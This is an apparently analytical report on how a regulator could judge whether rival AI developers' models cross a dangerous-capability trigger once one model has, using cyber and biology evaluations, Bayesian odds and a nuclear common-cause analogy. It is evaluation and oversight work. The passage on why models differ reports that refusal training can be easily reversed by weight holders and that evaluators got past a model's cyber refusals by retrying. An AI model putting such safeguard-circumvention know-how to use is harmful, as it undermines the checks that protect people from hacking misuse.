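Old benchmarks cause a different problem because a small change in a high score greatly changes the capability estimate. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and the same steepness of 0.15, a score of 98% implies a capability of 156, and 99% implies 161. One question on a 100-question test therefore changes the estimate by nearly 5 points, equivalent to doubling effective compute. According to Kearns, the Open LLM Leaderboard closed to new models in March 2025 because its benchmarks missed improvements in reasoning and agentic ability. Pimpale and colleagues had used the same benchmarks to compare their methods.

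If B's training data included benchmark answers, its ordinary scores would be too high and the regulator might halt a run that was below the trigger. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for such contamination.

New post-training methods can change the relationship between ordinary scores and the trigger. Ruan and colleagues could predict how much stronger models would gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, because they had tried it on weaker models. They had no comparable data for extensive fine-tuning or heavy computing when the model is used. Cai and colleagues count each fine-tuned version as a separate family because fine-tuning's effects are hard to predict. In the Yi-1.5 family, the chat version was clearly better at following instructions but hardly different in other skills. If B adds months of reinforcement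 learning on hacking tasks, intrusion skill could rise much more than exam scores.

The regulator should therefore ask B for new scores after each major stage of post-training. For C, D and E, planned compute is still useful alongside scores because it shows how much of each run remains. Scores from several checkpoints of C's run would also show whether C is improving faster or more slowly than A did at the same compute.

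### Asking for scores before asking for exact compute

If the regulator already had one of Epoch's "confident" estimates of B's compute, a full audit of B's chips and training logs would reduce its uncertainty about B's capability by roughly estimated less than a tenth. This assumes an efficiency spread of 0.63 factors of ten, derived from the Mertens data, and 15 index points for each factor of ten. A "confident" estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three, which would give the regulator's estimate of B's capability a standard deviation of about 10.4 points. Knowing B's compute exactly would lower that to about 9.5 points.

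Suppose five or six benchmark scores placed B's model on the index with a standard deviation of 3 points. That figure is an assumption, but even at 6 points the estimate would be better than the one from exact compute. The scores would also be quicker to obtain than an audit.

The benchmarks should be hard enough that B's model gets a fair number of questions wrong, and at least one should test a skill close to the trigger, such as programming if the trigger is about hacking. B's testers should use the same tools, prompts and number of attempts as A's testers.

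The regulator also needs a curve relating those scores to performance on the trigger test. It could build one by running the test, including its easier tasks, on older models from several developers. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 carefully chosen models gave nearly the same curves as the full set of 47, while randomly chosen models did much worse. They chose whole model families that covered a wide range of ability and included models specialised in code. A regulator could run those tests before any model crosses the trigger. After A crosses it, the regulator would need only B's scores to make a first estimate.

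## Differences between developers in cyber, biological and AI-research abilities

Suppose B's model scores about the same as A's on a general capability index. The trigger concerns breaking into networks, and B's model could be much better or worse at that than its general score suggests. The regulator needs to know how often models with similar general ability also have similar ability in a particular hazardous area.

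Mertens and colleagues repeated their regression with MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The gap in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles was a factor of 186, compared with 41 on general academic questions. They suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

A 186-fold gap implies an efficiency spread of about 0.89 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.63 for general questions. If a model's efficiency in mathematics is its general efficiency plus an independent specialist part, that part has a spread of √(0.89² − 0.63²), or about 0.6 orders of magnitude. Two models with the same general ability would then typically differ by a factor of about eight in effective compute for mathematics.

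That figure is rough. Some of the extra spread may be noise, because 11 models were given no worked examples on the mathematics test, while most were given four. Mathematics also isn't a hazard, so the regulator needs tests of the hazards themselves. The most useful are cases where one evaluator gave the same test to several developers' models.

### Cyber: attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

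In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for each true success rate, assuming independent attempts.

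| Model | Attempts finished | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

These runs don't establish a ranking. If the later Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, chance would split their nine successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. To distinguish reliably between success rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. At that price, 40 attempts would cost about $3,400, a tiny fraction of the cost of halting a frontier run.

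But a ranking may not matter much to the regulator, because even one genuine success shows that a model can complete the attack. If the trigger had been finishing "The Last Ones", Anthropic's model crossing it would have correctly suggested that OpenAI's model could too. OpenAI's model also finished it, in results published about a month later.

Mythos Preview's cyber abilities would have been a worse guide to those of some other companies' models. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI gathered scores on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks, and confirmed with Irregular that the scores were comparable between developers. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. Those two models may also have been weaker in general, so specialisation may not explain the whole gap.

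Easy tests can make models look more alike than they are. AISI has six self-contained tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process. When Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, it put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about three. But the 90% intervals (3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months) overlap, and some of the scores came from developers' own tests.

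Epoch found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 and that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. A comparison between companies can therefore go out of date without either announcing a new model.

The gap between developers also varies by cyber skill. Epoch judges that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, which are working attacks on known flaws. It is less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at it. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity. Many companies' models would probably have crossed a trigger for finding flaws by then, but fewer would have crossed one for exploiting them.

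Results on short tasks can overstate how similar two models are on long ones. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on 70 short tasks, at all four difficulty levels. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network, it matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and got no further overall than the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

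The closest real counterpart to A's crossing came in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of part of a simulated network with much stronger protections and no planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Eleven successes in 11 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 72%. But AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was responding, and a set-up error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended.

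OpenAI went from failing every attempt with GPT-5.6 Sol to succeeding every time with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A rival model slightly behind Astra in general ability might therefore still fail every attempt. The reported results cover only OpenAI's models, so they can't show whether another developer's model would also cross the trigger. Claude Fable 5.1, two points behind Astra on Epoch's general index, would be an obvious model to test.

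### Biology: expert-level tests and help in the laboratory

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers practical virology, such as how to troubleshoot an experiment, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes early results against experts who answered questions in their own fields. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro better than 67%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than 75%. OpenAI's later model o3 did better than 95%. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 was larger than the gap between the three companies' earlier models.

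Models from many developers now pass tests of this kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, while the experts' reference score was 31%. The weakest model was 17 percentage points above the experts and 13 below the best model. Beam's own developer ran the comparison and Beam came first, so the ranking may be biased. SecureBio, whose dashboard covers nine companies, has independently found that frontier models beat experts.

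The pattern also holds outside question-and-answer tests. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested beat the median expert on all three computer-based tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both got perfect scores on one of them.

If the trigger were "scores higher than experts", we could infer from A's crossing that almost every other frontier developer had crossed it too. But the trigger would be nearly useless for deciding whom to halt, because rivals' released models would already have crossed it.

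Refusals complicate the comparison. When SecureBio tested an unreleased model, two of the strongest rivals, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some tests. If a model refuses half the questions and answers 60% of the rest correctly, its raw score is 30%, about the same as the experts'. Counting only the questions it answered raises its score to 60%, but that could be too high if the model mostly refused the hardest questions. It is better to test a version trained without refusals, as SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes, and the regulator should ask every developer for one.

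Tests that can be compared between developers are also only part of the evidence. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch considers these the only evaluations that outsiders can easily compare between companies.

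It is much less clear what high scores mean for someone in a laboratory. A novice has to ask the right questions, recognise a bad answer and carry out the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of its kind, in which novices did physical laboratory work with either language models or only the internet to help them. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew which results came from which group.

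About 5% of the group with language models completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could have lowered the novices' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. Models with expert-level test scores did not clearly improve the novices' performance in the laboratory.

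However, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. The results could differ because the tasks or the kind of support differed. Newer models may also help more than those of mid-2025.

The trial measured the benefit of having language models, not the differences between developers' models. If developer A's model crossed a trigger defined as real help to novices, and developer B's model scored the same on a virology test, the equal score would show that B's model had similar knowledge. The regulator still would not know how well novices could use that knowledge.

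### AI research: common tests cover only part of the work

METR's time horizons are the closest to a common measure, because METR runs the same software tasks on several companies' models. Under METR's usual scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was roughly equal to Opus 4.6's, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a considerable difference.

Software ability has grown at about the same pace as cyber ability. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks that frontier models complete 80% of the time has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The two abilities may have common causes, in which case a company that leaps ahead in one is likely to do well in the other. But the two averages can rise together even if different companies lead in each. A stronger check would be whether,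 among models released at about the same time, those unusually good at cyber tasks were also unusually good at software.

Programming is only part of AI research. Researchers also judge which experiments are worth running, notice when a result is wrong and decide what to try next. RE-Bench comes closer to measuring AI research ability than a programming benchmark does because it tests research engineering, but the model still starts with a defined problem.

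To assess whether a model can carry out the whole AI research process, the regulator has to rely mainly on developers' own judgements. It can't repeat those judgements on B's model just by reading another company's conclusions.

An outside evaluator could give A's and B's models the same unpublished research question, the same chips and two weeks each, then ask researchers to judge the results without knowing which model produced them. This would compare the models, but it would not show how much either one speeds up its own company, because that also depends on the company's staff and its supply of chips for experiments.

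### Why models with equal general ability differ

Training data is the simplest cause of these differences. Training on extra code made CodeLlama better at programming, and training on a large collection of security exercises could similarly improve a model's intrusion skills with little effect on its general score.

Reinforcement learning can widen the gap further, especially where a computer can check the result. Software can test whether a program works or whether a model has taken over a simulated network, so a developer can set thousands of practice tasks and reward success automatically. Laboratory work takes days and usually needs a person to judge it, so differences in reinforcement learning probably separate developers more in cyber than in practical biology. The Mertens data exclude reasoning models, which rely heavily on this training, so the 186-fold gap in mathematics may understate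 how much developers can now differ on tasks with checkable answers.

Developers can also deliberately make a model less capable in a hazardous field. If B removed most virology papers from its pre-training data, B's model might match A's in programming and general reasoning but know much less virology. Such filtering offers less protection if the model can search the literature while it works.

Refusal training, unlike filtering, leaves the knowledge in the model and teaches it to decline requests. AISI notes that anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can often reverse this training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The regulator should ask B which method it used, because effective filtering is a reason to lower the estimate of what B's model can do, while refusal training only makes the ability harder for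 ordinary users to reach.

A company's products affect all these choices. A company that sells coding assistants has good reason to collect code and train its models on long software tasks. AISI regards software engineering as a broader skill related to cyber, so stronger hacking ability may follow even if the company never aimed for it. A company that sells tools to biologists has a similar reason to improve its models' laboratory knowledge. Outsiders can see a company's products much more easily than its training data, so the products are a useful but crude clue to its models' abilities.

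### How well a crossing carries over

The table gives a judgement for a rival whose finished model has about the same general ability as the trigger model.

| What the trigger model did | How well the crossing carries over | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Solved short cyber tasks | Well among leading developers | Scores near the maximum hide differences |
| Took over a weakly defended network | Fairly well, but not to every frontier developer | Models with equal short-task scores can stall in long attacks |
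| Took over a hardened network | Unknown | The reported results come from one company |
| Beat experts on biology questions | Very well | The rival may have filtered its training data |
| Gave novices real help in a laboratory | Uncertain | The Hong trial did not compare developers |
| Completed long software tasks | Fairly well | Time horizons have wide intervals |
| Sped up its own company's AI research | Poorly | The result depends on the company as well as the model |

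A's model broke into a well-defended network, the kind of target for which there is the least evidence about rivals' models. B's model has the same general score as A's, which is a good reason to run the same test on it soon. If the regulator has time for only one other measurement, it should be a long attack on a less protected network, with partial progress recorded, because short security puzzles could make B's model look closer to A's than it is.

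## Turning one crossing into a probability for an untested run

The regulator has A's test result, an estimate of B's training compute and perhaps some of B's benchmark scores. It needs to turn A's result into a probability that B's finished model will be above the trigger. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the inputs. All inputs for the five developers are assumptions.

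### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

odds after A's crossing = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds before the crossing are the regulator's prior odds that B's model is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is the probability of A's crossing if B's model is dangerous, divided by its probability if B's model isn't.

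Suppose the regulator had given any run of this size a 10% chance of reaching the trigger. If B's model is above the trigger, the ability can't be very hard to reach at this scale, and the regulator would have given A, say, a 30% chance of crossing. If B's model is below it, the regulator would have given A a 7.5% chance. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds for B rise from 1/9 to 4/9. This raises the probability from 10% to 31%, which still leaves B's model more likely to be below the trigger.

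The prior for B has to predate A's crossing. If a regulator asks its experts about B after they have heard A's result, and then multiplies their odds by the likelihood ratio, it counts that result twice.

The likelihood ratio also differs from the reliability of A's test. Even if testers were certain that A's model has the ability, the ratio could still be 1, for instance if the ability came from a dataset that nobody else has.

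### What the runs share

A run's distance from the trigger can be measured in factors of ten of effective compute. A model at +1 has ten times as much as the ability requires, and a model at −1 has a tenth. The distance has two parts:

distance = part shared by all runs of that scale + part specific to the developer and model

The shared part depends on how much effective compute the ability requires, which nobody knows before the first crossing. If the ability requires less than the regulator thought, every run of A's size is more likely to reach it. The specific part comes from a developer's data, methods and luck. The scaling law of Ruan and colleagues similarly separates what all model families share from what is specific to each.

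A's crossing is evidence about B only through the shared part. The correlation between their distances, r, is the shared part's fraction of the total variance:

r = shared variance ÷ (shared variance + specific variance)

If both parts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the prior for each run was 50%, then

chance for B after A's crossing = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. To see why, plot A's distance on one axis and B's on the other, then stretch the plot until the cloud of possible outcomes is round. Every direction from the centre is now equally likely, so the chance that both models are above the trigger is the angle of the wedge where both are above it, divided by a full circle. With no correlation, the wedge is 90 degrees. With r = 0.5 it widens to 120 degrees, a third of the circle. A alone is above the trigger in half the circle, so B is above it in two-thirds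 of the cases where A is.

With a lower prior there is no such simple formula, but the chance can be calculated numerically.

| Correlation | Chance for B, from 50% | Likelihood ratio | Chance for B, from 10% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 1.3 | 17% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.0 | 32% | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 3.9 | 56% | 12 |

The likelihood ratio is larger when the prior is low, because a surprising crossing is stronger evidence that the ability is easy. The final probability is still lower than with a high prior, because B started further from the trigger.

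The correlation, r, depends partly on how much the regulator knew beforehand. Suppose the specific part has a standard deviation of 0.63 factors of ten, the efficiency spread implied by Mertens and colleagues' data. If the regulator's uncertainty about the compute required had a standard deviation of one factor of ten, r is 0.72, and A's crossing raises a 50% prior for B to 75%. If that standard deviation was 0.3, r is 0.18, and the crossing raises the prior to 56%. A regulator with good forecasts learns less about B from A's crossing because most of its remaining uncertainty concerns B itself.

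Past crossings can't yet determine r either. Suppose there were ten earlier cases in which one model crossed a trigger and the regulator had thought a rival as likely as not to be above it. If seven of the ten rivals turned out to be above, the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%, which corresponds to a correlation between −0.46 and 0.98. For now, r has to be a judgement, and a regulator that announces a single probability should say which value of r it used.

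### Allowing for compute

The arcsine formula treats A and B as runs of the same size and uses only the fact that A crossed. The regulator can make a better estimate if it also knows B's compute and how far A is above the trigger.

Take the case where A only just crossed. A's effective compute is then almost exactly what the ability requires, so B crosses if its effective compute is higher than A's. Let d be the difference in training compute in factors of ten, log₁₀(B's compute ÷ A's compute), and let s be the efficiency spread. A and B each vary by s, and independent variances add, so the difference between their efficiencies has a standard deviation of s√2. This gives

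chance for B = Φ(d ÷ (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If A crossed by a margin of m factors of ten, d + m replaces d. The formula assumes that the regulator had little idea beforehand how much compute the ability required, and that A is an ordinary run of its size.

The spread of 0.63 is the base-10 logarithm of the 41-fold gap in model efficiency (1.61), divided by 2.56, the number of standard deviations between the 10th and 90th percentiles of a normal distribution. Flagship models may differ less, so the table also shows an assumed narrow spread of 0.2, at which a model one standard deviation above average performs as if it had 1.6 times its compute. Half a factor of ten means A has about 3.2 times the effective compute it needs.

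| B's compute | A just crossed, s = 0.63 | A just crossed, s = 0.2 | A crossed by half a factor of ten, s = 0.63 | A crossed by half a factor of ten, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's | 50% | 50% | 71% | 96% |
| Half of A's | 37% | 14% | 59% | 76% |
| A tenth of A's | 13% | 0.02% | 29% | 4% |

A wide spread in efficiency weakens both the case for halting B and the case for leaving small runs alone. If A crosses comfortably, B, with the same compute, has a 71% chance of crossing under the wide spread, compared with 96% under the narrow one. If A barely crosses, a run with a tenth of A's compute has a 13% chance under the wide spread and practically none under the narrow one. A developer can't consistently argue that efficiency varies so much that A's result is weak evidence about its own large run, and also that its small run is obviously safe because of its size.

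If A only just crossed the trigger, the four rivals' finished models each have between a 46% (C) and 54% (D) chance of crossing it with the wide spread. With the narrow spread, the range is still only 37% to 61%.

A's margin matters much more, and testers may be able to estimate it from A's saved checkpoints. If the checkpoint from about 0.32 × 10²⁷ FLOP could already break into the network after similar post-training, then A crossed the trigger by about half an order of magnitude of compute. If B used the same compute as A, that finding would raise B's probability of crossing from 50% to 71% or 96%.

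Error in B's compute estimate matters mainly when the spread is narrow. An estimate that Epoch labels "confident" has a standard deviation of about 0.29 orders of magnitude. Including this uncertainty raises the chance that a run with a tenth of A's compute would cross the trigger from 0.02% to 0.7% with the narrow spread, but only from 13% to 14% with the wide one.

The figure of 0.63 leaves out differences between developers. Mertens and colleagues calculated the 41-fold gap after removing each developer's average advantage, so it describes models from the same company, but A and B come from different companies. Across the ten major developers in their main regression, the estimated advantages have a standard deviation of about 0.46 factors of ten. Combining the two gives √(0.63² + 0.46²), or 0.78. That is probably too high, because some of the estimated variation between developers is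 estimation error. Using 0.78 would lower B's 71% to 67% and raise the 13% for a run with a tenth of A's compute to 18%.

### The first model to cross is often a good one

The 50% in the table is too high if testers had already examined several runs and A's model was the best of them. Suppose they had tested four, including A's. B's run is a fifth, and the regulator knows of no difference among the five. Before any tests, each had an equal chance of producing the best model. B's model beats A's only if it is the best of all five, so the chance that it does is 1/5.

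If n comparable runs have been tested and A is the best, an untested one beats it with probability 1/(n + 1). The calculation doesn't require a bell curve or an estimate of the correlation. Only comparable runs count toward n, because a hundred failures by last year's much smaller models don't show that A is exceptional for its size.

For B, crossing the trigger is the same as beating A only if A barely crossed. If A is the best of four and crossed by half an order of magnitude, B has about a 42% chance of crossing with the wide spread, compared with 71% for an ordinary A. With the narrow spread, the chance is 89% instead of 96%. Being the best of four suggests that A was unusually efficient, and with a wider spread, that efficiency could explain more of A's success.

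In the example, A is the only run tested, so it was not picked as the best of several. If A was tested first only because it finished first, and its schedule had nothing to do with its skill, there is no selection effect to correct for. But A may have come first because it was ahead, or because it trained heavily on security tasks and asked for an early test. The regulator should find out why A's result came first.

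### Negative tests of other runs

Suppose B now takes the test and fails to break in. What does that mean for C, if C's finished model will be of similar scale?

With a 50% prior and r = 0.5, the normal model happens to reduce to a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century:

chance for the next run = (crossings + 1) ÷ (tests + 2)

At this correlation, the regulator's uncertainty about the share of similar runs that cross is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so after A's crossing alone, the chance for C is about 67%. One negative result lowers it to 50%, two to 40% and three to 33%. If the prior was 50%, one crossing and one negative result bring the chance back to 50% at any correlation, because the two results are equally strong evidence in opposite directions.

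The 33% probability after one crossing in four tests is higher than the 1/5 found earlier for a similar record. The earlier calculation assumed that A had barely crossed, while here the regulator knows only that A crossed, perhaps by a wide margin.

Negative tests are less reliable than this arithmetic assumes. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat a set of tests as a way to find a lower bound on how dangerous a system is. Their tests are ranked by severity, and the estimate is the highest level that any test shows the system can reach. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level above a threshold, the chance of detecting that a system has passed the threshold is

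1 − e^(−sensitivity × margin)

With an assumed sensitivity of 2 per unit of danger, the tests detect 18% of systems 0.1 units above the threshold, 63% of those 0.5 units above it, and 86% of those 1 unit above it. They usually miss systems that have only just crossed. Bova and colleagues describe this as a lag between a crossing and its discovery, and name competition between developers and uncertainty about the pace of progress as two causes of poor testing.

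Suppose B's test misses 40% of dangerous models. After A's crossing, B's and C's models each have a 67% chance of being dangerous. A negative result for B lowers its chance to 44%, but lowers C's only to 61%. If the test were perfect, the same result would lower C's chance to 50%. A regulator that wants to release C's run therefore learns much more from testing C's model than from testing other developers' models.

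### False positives and shared tests

Bova and colleagues assume that a system always fails tests for dangers beyond its true level, so their model includes misses but no false positives. Real tests can produce false positives through leaked answers or scoring mistakes, and these false positives weaken every later step of the inference.

With the 10% prior and a correlation of 0.5, suppose the test never misses the ability but wrongly passes 10% of models that are below the trigger. Among 100 models, about 10 would pass because they have the ability and 9 by mistake. A's pass therefore means it has only a slightly better than even chance of having the ability, and the chance for B rises to 21% instead of 32%. With a 50% prior, the same error rate would only reduce B's chance from 67% to 64%. False positives distort the estimate most when a crossing is a surprise, which is also when a regulator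 is most likely to feel that it must act on the result at once. Repeating A's test should come before halting anyone else's run, unless the delay itself is dangerous.

The next step is to give B the same test, but both results may be wrong for the same reason. If B passes and the errors are independent, the chance that B's model has the ability rises from 21% to 72%. Suppose instead that there was a 10% chance of a flaw in the test, such as a key left in a log, that would let every model pass. A single test is as unreliable as before, but B's pass now raises the chance only to 30%, because a flawed test would explain both passes.

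That doubt would remain even if ten more developers' models passed the same test. A second test with different targets, built by a different team, would reduce it much more.

### When the bell curve is wrong

The arcsine results of 56%, 67% and 80% also hold for a distribution with more extreme outcomes, as long as its contours keep the same oval shape. This is because they depend on the directions in the plot, not on how far the cloud extends.

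The very small probabilities depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. With the narrow spread, a run with a tenth of A's compute had a 0.02% chance of crossing. That chance rises to 0.4% if differences in efficiency between runs have the same standard deviation but heavier tails (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom). With the wide spread, the same change lowers the chance from 13% to 7%, because heavier tails put more outcomes near the middle as well as at the extremes. Nobody has enough data on frontier runs to choose between the two distributions, so I would read 0.02% only as "very unlikely".

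### When developers aren't interchangeable

The statistical model so far gives every pair of runs the same correlation. But A's next run should resemble A's model more closely than B's run does, because A will reuse its data and methods.

Hierarchical models handle this by including a separate term for variation at each level of the data. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses one normally distributed term for developers and another for the models within each developer. Its data are models' answers about existential risk rather than measures of their abilities, but the same structure can be used for abilities. The regulator would add a third term for what all runs of the same scale have in common.

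Suppose these terms have standard deviations of 0.63 for the shared part, 0.46 for developers and 0.63 for individual models. Two runs from different developers share only the first term, so their correlation is 0.39. Two runs from one developer share the first two terms, so their correlation is 0.61. If each run starts with a 50% chance of crossing, A's crossing raises that chance to 63% for B and 71% for A's next run. If C had bought the same security exercises as A, the regulator could add a term that only A and C share.

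*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a framework, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, for analysing test results with hierarchical Bayesian models. It uses partial pooling, in which results from one group inform the estimates for others. The fewer results an estimate is based on, the more it moves towards the group average. The framework is designed partly for expensive evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and the paper mentions model families and developers as possible levels. In a model of this kind, a developer with no results, such as B after A's crossing, gets the group average with a wide margin of error.

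Luettgau and colleagues also criticise thresholds that rely on a single measured score. If the danger line is 25% correct answers, a score of 75% is clearly over it, but treating 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky makes little sense. They argue for probabilistic criteria instead. For example, GPT-5.5 finished AISI's simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, there is about a 71% chance that its true rate is above 25%. The regulator could include that 71% in its estimate for B, just as it would include its doubt about a precautionary crossing.

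These methods still require judgement. One recorded crossing isn't enough to show how much developers differ in their chances of reaching this trigger, so the answer depends largely on the assumptions about each term.

### Common causes in nuclear plants

Nuclear safety engineers have made a similar inference for decades. A plant keeps several emergency diesel generators so that one can fail without disaster. When one does fail, engineers need to estimate the probability that the others would have failed too.

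The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out its approach in 2018. For a pair of components, NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* gives the chance that both fail, once one has failed because of a particular deficiency, as

α₁ × Q + α₂

Q is the ordinary probability that a component fails. α₂ is the fraction of failure events in which a shared cause disables both components, and α₁ is the fraction in which only one fails. If Q is 1% and α₂ is 5%, learning that one component has failed raises the probability that the other has failed from 1% to about 6%.

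With a 10% prior, a correlation of 0.5 between A and B raised B's chance to 32%. The NRC formula gives the same rise when α₂ is about 0.25. A regulator may find it easier to ask its experts whether a quarter of crossings would come from a cause that takes both models over the trigger than to ask for a correlation coefficient.

NRC distinguishes the shared cause from the coupling factor, which is the condition that lets one cause affect several components. For example, poor maintenance is a cause, and having one crew maintain every generator is a coupling factor. For A and B, the cause might be a set of security exercises, and the coupling factor might be a supplier that sells those exercises to both.

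The hard part is deciding how broadly to describe the cause. In one of NRC's cases, a diesel generator failed to start because paint had jammed two rods in its fuel system. NRC did not consider the failure independent, even though nobody had recently painted the other generator, because the plant had failed to check that equipment still worked after maintenance, and that failure could have affected the other generator in a different way. In another case, a generator leaked oil because a plastic shipping plug had not been replaced with a metal cap. The other four generators had metal caps, but NRC still treated the faulty purchasing process as a potential common cause.

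Similarly, B may lack A's exact dataset but have trained its model on other security tasks with the same reinforcement-learning method. Checking only for the dataset would miss the connection. But the regulator shouldn't always describe causes as broadly as NRC does. NRC judges how serious a plant's management failure was, so it has reason to look for the general deficiency behind a broken part. If an AI regulator described the cause of A's crossing as "training a very large model", every frontier developer would share that cause, and the analysis wouldn't help tell them apart.

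NRC also refuses to treat successful tests of the other components as proof that there was no common cause. It is estimating the risk from a past deficiency, and if it gave full credit for every component that worked, any event that didn't damage the reactor core would appear to have carried no risk. It adds that a component can pass a test and still fail later, while the plant needs it.

The risk-analysis company RiskSpectrum takes a somewhat different view in slides on the same process. When a plant tests its components at staggered times, some combinations of joint failure can be excluded, and others may become less likely. The AI regulator should lean towards RiskSpectrum's view, because it wants to know what B's model can do now, and a good negative test of B is direct evidence of that. NRC's warning about later failure still applies to C, D and E, because developers will keep training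 a checkpoint that passes today.

NRC acknowledges weaknesses in its method that the AI model shares. The formula assumes that the components in a group are interchangeable. NRC also estimates the α values from failures with many different causes, so the result may be too high or too low for any particular cause. NRC has sponsored research on estimating the values separately for each kind of cause, and other NRC guidance has a section on these "causal alpha factors".

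An AI regulator has no comparable record of crossings from which to estimate α₂, either overall or for each cause. But if experiments on A's model suggest that its ability came from a cause B shares, the regulator should raise its estimate of the correlation before calculating B's chance of crossing.

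## How the estimate changes as know-how spreads

The probabilities so far apply to runs that were under way when A crossed the trigger. B will probably start another run within months, with more computing power and better methods, some of which may come from A. B's next model may therefore cross the trigger even if its current one is below it. How soon this happens depends on how quickly developers catch up with each other.

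### How quickly rivals have followed

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Some new leaders came from the same developer as the model they replaced. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scored higher than GPT-5.4 Pro, and both are OpenAI's. A better measure for the regulator is how long each developer took to reach a fixed score, because a trigger also stays fixed when the leader improves. The dates for this measure come from the scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in mid-2026.

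| Developer | First model at 150 or above | Months after OpenAI | First model at 155 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 3.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 6.0 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 |
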